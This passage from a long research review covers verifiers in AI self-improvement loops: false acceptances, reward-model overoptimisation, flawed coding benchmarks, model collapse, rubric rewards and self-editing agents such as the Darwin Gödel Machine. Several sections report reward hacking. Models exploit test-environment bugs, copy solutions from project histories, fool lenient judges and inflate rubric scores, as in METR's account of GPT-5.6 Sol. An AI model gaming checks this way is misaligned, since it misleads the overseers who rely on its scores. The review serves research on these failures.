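Here t is training time, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. With α > β, the gap narrows and both kinds of improvement slow down. If half of the possible gain comes in the first two rounds, half of the remaining gain comes in the next two. Improvement stops when the gap reaches b/k, where E is zero.

Suppose U_s starts at 100 and U_v at 80, α is twice β, and b/k is 4. The gap falls from 20 to 4. Since the solver improves twice as fast, U_s falls by 32, to 68, while U_v falls by 16, to 64. The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start, because the verifier improved too. A wider initial gap would have led to a better final result.

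The prediction that progress may stop before the gap closes is less secure than the prediction that it slows. Sun and colleagues first assume that E is zero only when the gap is zero, which would eventually close the gap completely. The leftover gap of b/k appears only when they replace the unknown curve for E with a straight line. The resulting equations closely fit ten rounds of training, but they do not explain what happens inside the network.

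Other experiments show the same slowdown. Qi and colleagues' 4B model gained 9.7 points in its first round, 2.6 in its second and 0.8 in its third. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds. Sun and colleagues found that a model that had already been through reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than one that hadn't.

If the verifier limits how much the model can improve, better information from outside should raise that limit. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the MATH training problems rose to 52.5% on average, compared with 49.2% for the closed loop. The gain was similar whether the outside answers were added early, late or throughout training. They did not help on GSM8K, where the closed loop had already reached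 88.7%.

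## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes and the search gets stronger?

Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. How much its approval means depends on how often the model is right:

| Right answers in 10,000 attempts | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

The verifier's error rates are the same in every row, but the model gets more answers wrong on harder problems, so a larger share of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. Similarly, when a disease is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test is accurate. A self-improvement loop is supposed to make progress on problems the model seldom solves, so a verifier that works well on easy problems may fail on the ones that matter most.

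In the middle row, training on the accepted answers could still raise accuracy from 1% to 34%. Whether further rounds would help depends on whether the verifier keeps passing the same wrong answers. In the last row, 99.5% of the training data would be wrong.

### More attempts do not make accepted answers more reliable

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that a right answer passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. Each attempt then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance of submitting a right answer is

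S_N = (τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. If the model is right 1% of the time and the verifier passes 2% of wrong answers, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer, but the system submits a right answer only 32% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, at least one is almost certainly right, but the system still submits a right answer only 34% of the time.

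*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already found this ceiling in practice. The researchers had models write short Python programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the original tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

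They also calculated how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does some harm. The best number was often below 10, even ignoring the cost of generating them. Problems that take many attempts are usually hard, so a program that passes on the 150th attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. When a wrong program does more harm than a right one does good, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

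In Iyengar's newer measurements of 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the original HumanEval tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while another is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 88% of the first model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the second's. The trend still complicates self-improvement, because as a model improves, the verifier's false acceptance rate can rise well above the 2% that its developers measured at the start.

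The same thing can happen when a language model is the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Pursuing a learned score too hard

Many verifiers give a score instead of a pass or a fail. A common example is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when answers are optimised more and more strongly for such a score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used one reward model as the "gold standard" and trained others to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the imitations, either by picking the highest-scoring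 of n samples or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly gives its highest score. The top-scoring answer among 10 samples will almost never be that nonsense, but among 100,000 it almost certainly will be. More attempts can therefore make the chosen answer worse when it is picked by score, although they don't change the reliability of answers accepted by a pass/fail filter.

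The highest-scoring answer is more likely to be right in some subjects than in others. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. Picking the answer with the highest score gave 86–93% accuracy on the maths problems in MATH-500, but only about 43% on the science questions in GPQA. On GPQA, filtering the answers with a single call to a language-model judge did better (46–49%).

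Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ measures how much the answers vary in true quality, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Optimising harder raises K, but once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit. Data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the limit by only about 38%.

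The theory makes a large simplification by treating the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. Even so, the shape it predicts closely matched experiments in which reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights learned from a 70-billion-weight one, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory suggests that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as they collect more judgements.

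### Flawed tests and cheating in 2026

Recent audits of coding benchmarks found that tests often reject correct solutions and sometimes pass wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 real software issues that experts had already screened for faulty tests. Engineers reviewed the 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set. In 35.5% of the reviewed issues, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they tested features that the description did not ask for.

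A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to release notes that described a requirement missing from the task description.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers found 34.1% broken. Many of the tests were too strict, but some would pass an incomplete solution. The engineers found this second problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the automated review found it in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so at least 7.7% of the tasks were both broken and passed, even using the lower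 estimate of broken tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These are tests of finished models, but developers can use similar tests as rewards in training. A longer search also finds more of the tests' weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker looked for incorrect programs that would pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

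Cheating can make it hard even to say how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

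| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other test results, it believed that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, so the highest figure probably reflects the scoring more than the model's abilities. In a training loop, a verifier that failed to detect the cheating would reward it.

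### How much harm do mistaken rewards do?

Gupta and Joshi agree with Egashira and colleagues that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. In one experiment they cite, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a language-model judge sometimes approved empty answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge's errors.

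Replacing a rule-based checker with a language-model judge can be risky, even if the judge is more flexible. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers, often because of their format, but passed no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones.

Naturally occurring verifier errors may do much less damage than deliberately planted ones, at least in small models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared models trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, with models trained on about 105 extra tests per problem. Rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on new problems was only 0.20 points lower. About half of the programs counted as false passes were wrong, and the rest reflected problems with the tests.

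The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and training did not make these programs more common. The loop seems to have rewarded ordinary mistakes without teaching the models to look for weaknesses in the tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights and most runs lasted 400 steps, so the result does not rule out a larger effect in models that are much better at searching.

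### Model collapse

A model can also deteriorate when nothing rewards its mistakes. In model collapse, each new model trains on the unfiltered output of the previous one, and the results get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2024. According to the summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), they found that errors first accumulate and the model drifts away from the real data, and that rare events later disappear permanently.

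A model can lose a rare answer by chance alone. If it gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of not including that answer. If the answer is missing, a new model that copies the frequencies in the set will never give it.

Critics replied that developers do not have to throw away their old data. To see why this matters, suppose a model only has to estimate an average. It starts with n real measurements, each with variance σ², and produces n new samples in every round. If the next model trains only on the new samples, each round adds a fresh error, and the variance of the estimate after t rounds is

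(t + 1) σ²/n

If the model trains on all the data so far, the new samples have less influence each time, and the variance is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(t + 1)²) σ²/n

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the variance is 101 times its starting value in the first case and less than 1.65 times in the second.

Researchers have proved related results for more complex models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists work showing that mixing real and generated data reduces collapse in several types of model, including linear models and some classifiers. Even a model that avoids complete collapse may lose some rare kinds of output. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of rare outputs will fall below a chosen fraction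 of its original level.

Keeping old data limits the damage, but a verifier can add information and improve the model. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a filter, the images degraded badly. When an outside verifier removed poor samples, the generator's final digits looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. They also show that an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse, although its errors limit the long-run gains.

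*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) extends this line of theory by examining when verification makes a model's own answers useful without additional real answers. It cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data worked better than unverified data and, in some settings, than the full human-written dataset.

Generate-and-verify loops therefore avoid the main cause of model collapse, which is training on everything the model produces. They can still lose variety, as the drops in pass@k at large k showed.

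### Defences and their measured effects

Developers can add more tests and keep some of them hidden. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered measured pass@k by as much as 28.9%. If developers never use the hidden tests as rewards, a widening gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests can show that the model is exploiting the visible ones. Stroebl and colleagues could detect the wrong programs only because they had a second set of tests.

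Testing a sample of answers before training can show where new tests are most needed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 answers per problem from the model before training, and the results predicted which problems' tests would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these mistaken rewards. But writing good tests is hard to automate. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote rejected a known correct solution.

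For systems that use tools, developers can also close loopholes in the environment. In one benchmark, this reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task completion rate.

Requiring an answer to pass several verifiers would screen out many more wrong answers if the verifiers' errors were independent. In the opening example, two independent verifiers would both pass a wrong answer only 0.04% of the time. On a problem the model solves in 1% of attempts, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 34% to 96%. On a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts, the share would still be only 20%.

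Real judges share many of their mistakes with each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six judges in a pool of eight. Taking a majority of nine calls instead of using one made almost no difference on MATH-500, but on GPQA it raised the accuracy of the submitted answers by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

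Retraining the verifier can correct errors that the model has started to exploit. In one set of experiments, researchers retrained a judge on examples that had fooled it. The average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. But a new search still found inputs that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers, so developers would probably have to keep retraining them.

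Resetting the verifier's passing score is sometimes enough to keep a stronger model's wrong answers from passing more often. Iyengar compared two Llama models and found that, with 16 of 19 reward models, the stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the weaker model's. The difference disappeared when the threshold for each Llama model was set to pass 90% of its right answers. This method requires some answers that developers already know to be right, and it doesn't work with pass/fail tests because they have no threshold to adjust.

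Developers can also use a trusted verifier on some training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on every tenth step, models that would have stopped improving too early kept improving but took longer. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick that had fooled the faulty verifier.

Early stopping avoids the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, but it prevents further improvement. As with majority-vote training, developers need some trusted answers to know when to stop. In one study of logic problems, the verifier's score and the true quality of the answers began to diverge after about 250 training steps.

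A system that is only searching for an answer can stop at the first one that passes a pass/fail verifier, because choosing at random among several passing answers is no more reliable. When Iyengar simulated stopping at the first accepted program, the success rate stayed about the same with 5–25% less computation.

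## Can the loop work where no program can verify the answer?

Checking a solution against an answer key can miss bad reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. An answer key doesn't help at all when the task is to prove a given statement, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because only the argument needs checking. The proof checker Lean can check it, but only after someone has translated it into Lean's formal language.

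Essays, research plans and business strategies have no answer key and no formal version that a program could check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended work makes up 56.4% of language model use. A loop for such work needs a verifier that relies on another standard, such as experts' marks, existing solutions, written criteria or measured results.

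### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. They observed that models trained only on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians then marked a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and give it a mark, for a reward of

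1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns this reward in full even if the faults it lists do not exist. The mathematicians therefore also marked the quality of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the researchers measured the improvement in the criticisms with the same meta-verifier they had used in training.

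The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. If both have the right format, its reward is

0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the assessment. A generator that claims a worthless proof is perfect earns 0. If it accurately describes the fatal flaw instead, it earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The best strategy is to find the faults and repair them before finishing. The "always-yes collapse" that Dash and colleagues saw is less of a danger here, because the generator can't raise s by judging itself more leniently.

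As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and take experts longer to find. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults in any analysis, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

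The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so the scores do not depend on the trained verifier.

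The whole system depends on the marks that mathematicians gave to contest proofs. Repeated analysis lets the system mark harder proofs, but only if the verifier has some chance of detecting each fault. If a single analysis has a 5% chance of detecting a fault, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the verifier never detects that kind of fault, the automatic procedure gives the proof full marks, and the next verifier is trained to accept it. The contest results don't show how often this would happen in research mathematics, where arguments can be much longer and less familiar.

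### Learning to find flaws from reference solutions

Having experts mark criticisms is expensive. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this expense by using existing solutions. The method relies on the fact that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible wrong solution, but can when it also sees a correct one.

The same model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, an attempt at it and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and a criticism, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also receives a reward when its verdict is correct. After training, the student can verify attempts without a reference solution. Training the student on its own text seems to matter, since training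 it to copy the teacher's finished criticisms brought no gain.

When the system is in use, the generator attempts a problem and the verifier either accepts the attempt or criticises it. The generator then revises, for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on science questions that it rarely or never got right when they first sampled its answers:

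| System | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 8.0% | 23.6% |

Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise from 1.5% to 21%, because revision with an untrained verifier barely helped. The comparison with the much larger Qwen3-235B is less fair, since that model could not revise its answers. In mathematics, the trained verifier at most doubled accuracy, and the system solved only 5.5% of the hardest problems.

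Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to train a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. During this training, the generator could revise its solutions in response to the verifier's criticisms, and its reward depended on whether the final answer matched the answer key. Its first attempts also improved. With no verifier present, pass@1 rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard maths problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR added nothing, so at least in this case, the plateau was due to the training method rather than the model.

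Most of the improvement in first attempts did not require the reference solutions. When the generator trained with its own untrained criticisms instead, its first attempts were right 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 31.2% when it trained with the better verifier. The references made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when the figures were 39.4% and 43.3%. Both versions still used an answer key to determine rewards.

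The trained verifier can criticise attempts at an unsolved problem even though there is no reference solution. But Wu and Raghunathan tested it only on problems with known answers, and the maths problems were about as difficult as those it had trained on. They do not settle whether the method would work for open-ended tasks. A reference essay would probably be harder to use than a reference solution, because another essay could differ from it in almost every respect and be just as good.

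### Scoring answers against written criteria

A rubric breaks the grading of an answer into criteria that a language model can check separately. Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. A rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to advising emergency care, 0.7 to asking about other symptoms and 0.3 to explaining possible causes. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An answer that advises emergency care and explains possible causes, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, would score 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

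In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong language model write a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. Training worked best when the judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the rubric and gave each answer a single overall mark. A model trained this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The score was 34.8% with rubrics written by people, 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers, and 23.9% with a simple mark out of ten and no rubric or reference. The language model could turn expert knowledge into useful criteria, but it wrote worse criteria without that knowledge. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers in the main HealthBench tests, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's biases.

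In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to research plans. One model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with features a good plan should have. The generator saw only the goal. A fixed copy of the generator graded the plans using a list of ten such features, which made grading easier than planning. The researchers also had to limit the plans' length, because longer plans covered more of the list and language-model judges tend to favour long answers.

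Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the rubric items. But they judged the plans without carrying them out, so their preference doesn't show that the plans would work. The rubrics also depend on what the original researchers did, so a plan with a better method than the published paper's could lose marks for it.

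Judging fiction is a matter of taste, but a model may still recognise better writing than it can produce. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories using a single fixed criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. A fixed copy of the original model judged the stories by comparing them in pairs, which is easier than scoring each one separately.

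With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. It still wrote less well than larger models, although its win rate against Qwen3-14B rose from 1.8% to 27.9%. On one fiction benchmark, the full method achieved a 73.9% win rate against the original model, while pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric achieved 69.6%, so the changing criteria explain only part of the gain. People still have to write the criteria, and when the list runs out, the target stops changing.

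*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a rising rubric score reflects real improvement. The researchers trained models to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Every 25 steps, three frontier models marked the answers again. The researchers then calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models marked as unmet. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

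Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, an answer that named only the drug might get full credit when the criterion required the drug and its dose. They also gave full credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for text that was on topic but missed the point.

Better verification did not fix gaps in the rubric. Even after training with the stronger verifier, frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but without it they preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers became less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges were also language models, so human confirmation would strengthen the result. It still illustrates the main risk of rubrics, which is that training can sacrifice any quality the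 criteria leave out.

Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step. When Motwani and colleagues dropped criteria at random, their model's win rate on the fiction benchmark rose from 57.5% to 65.7%. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's faults before training begins. With either approach, someone still has to decide what a good answer is.

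### Learning from results in the world

David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on human judgement limits how good a system can become. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. A system trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, because training steers it away from that strategy.

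"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an AI system's actions. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, a teaching assistant from exam results, and a system that designs materials from measurements of their strength. People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a result, while an expert who grades only the recipe is predicting one. Users would choose the goal and say whether the system was meeting it, and a neural network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward.

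The essay proposes a research direction and reports no experiments. Its strongest point is that a measurement can contradict what every expert believes, which no rubric written by those experts can do. But the measurement may still be a poor substitute for the goal. For example, a drug that slows the heart lowers a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such problems, but this works only if the user notices them. Some measurements also give almost no information about the effect of a particular action. Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a possible reward for a system that works on global warming, but a single proposal would hardly ever have a visible effect on those levels.

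Cost and delay are even larger obstacles. If each of the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had needed a $100 experiment, the experiments would have cost $530 million. If each experiment had lasted a month, the 10,400 training steps would have taken almost 870 years, even with all the experiments in a step running at once. A loop that relies on real experiments would therefore have to learn much more from each result. Goel and colleagues add that accurate simulators are infeasible in fields such as medicine, and that trial and error with a partly trained model could waste resources and raise ethical problems.

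Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan. It would then need fewer experiments, but its predictions would be least reliable for actions unlike any it had tried, and these are the most likely to lead to new discoveries. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug would still need real trials, and suggest that the delays from such testing may act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

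### Does skill at verifiable tasks carry over to other tasks?

Developers would have less need for these methods if training on maths and code also made models much better at open-ended work. Some skills do carry over. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on programming puzzles improved a model's maths. Wu and Raghunathan found that ordinary RLVR made a model slightly better at judging its own solutions. In the other direction, Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics on open-ended science questions also raised scores on a multiple-choice test.

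*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which training on both verifiable problems and open-ended questions scored with rubrics worked better than training on either alone. The study doesn't show that verifiable problems would have been enough, because the model practised on open-ended questions too.

Some evidence suggests that skills learned from problems with checkable answers do not transfer broadly. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers remained poor at writing and checking proofs, even though proving a theorem seems very similar to solving a competition maths problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did well at competition maths but poorly at following precise instructions, a weakness DeepSeek largely fixed with further training that included human preferences.

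Motwani and colleagues also cite work showing that the gap between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks has widened as developers have used more reinforcement learning. Training on verifiable tasks may still improve open-ended work, but more slowly. The widening gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training improves everything equally.

Partial transfer seems the most likely explanation for these results. Training on maths and code can teach a model to follow a long argument and notice contradictions, which should help it write a research plan. It gives the model much less practice in deciding which experiment is worth doing or which story a reader would enjoy. Researchers could measure the transfer directly by training one copy of a model only on verifiable tasks, then asking people to compare its essays and plans with those of a copy without this training, without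 telling them which is which.

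## Does getting better at tasks make a system better at improving itself?

Skill at AI research matters more to the argument for self-improvement than skill at writing stories or giving medical advice. A model that could design better training methods, write faster training code or choose more useful experiments would help its developers build a better successor, which could do the same job better. This is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one.

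Most of the loops described so far are not recursive in this sense. STaR made GPT-J better at school maths, but the researchers chose the problems and the training method, and these stayed the same however good the model became.

### What would count as evidence

A loop can keep raising a model's scores without getting better at raising them. Suppose the first round gains g points and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r) but never exceeds it. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with knights and knaves puzzles, r was about 0.3. At that rate, the total gain would never exceed about 14 points.

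If r is greater than 1, progress speeds up. But acceleration doesn't prove the loop is recursive, because developers usually add computation, data and staff at the same time.

A cleaner test would change only the system that does the improving. Researchers could give the old and new versions the same third system to improve, with the same time and budget, and compare the results. If the new version reliably produced the better result, it would have become better at improving systems, not just at tasks. They would then have to repeat the test over several generations, because an advantage in one generation might disappear in the next.

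### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs. A person provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a form of encryption on Google's own chips, describes the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve takes some programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
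2. Language models write changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best correct programs go back into the database, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve can keep its database varied by maintaining several separate populations or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. This shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because that code took up a small part of the total time, about 5% judging from these two figures.

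These figures come from Google, but the feedback is real because Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits. It is also weak, because if each generation of Gemini cut the next one's training time by 1%, halving that time would take about 69 generations. Faster training also may not make Gemini better at writing edits unless Google uses the saved time to train a better model.

People still have to define the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to open questions in mathematics, notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often found out what was missing from their instructions only by running the experiment. For example, someone who asks for the smallest container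 that holds a set of objects may not notice that they forgot to forbid overlaps until the system returns a tiny container with all the objects overlapping.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The programs in AlphaEvolve's database are usually not part of AlphaEvolve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to recursion because it edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would make it better at its goal. Such proofs are rarely feasible for real software, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes its code, runs the new version on coding problems and measures how well it does.

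The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model together with the program that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent proposes and makes a change to its own program, creating a new agent. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive. The system is more likely to pick agents that score well, but it keeps weaker ones available because they may lead to better agents.

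After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a test based on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step where the agent generated several solutions and chose among them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

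The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the edits, so later agents could not use their improvements to improve themselves further. This version did significantly worse than the full system. The comparison is close to the test described above and is some of the best public evidence of recursion. Editing an agent's program is itself a coding task, so it makes sense that an agent with better coding tools would make better edits.

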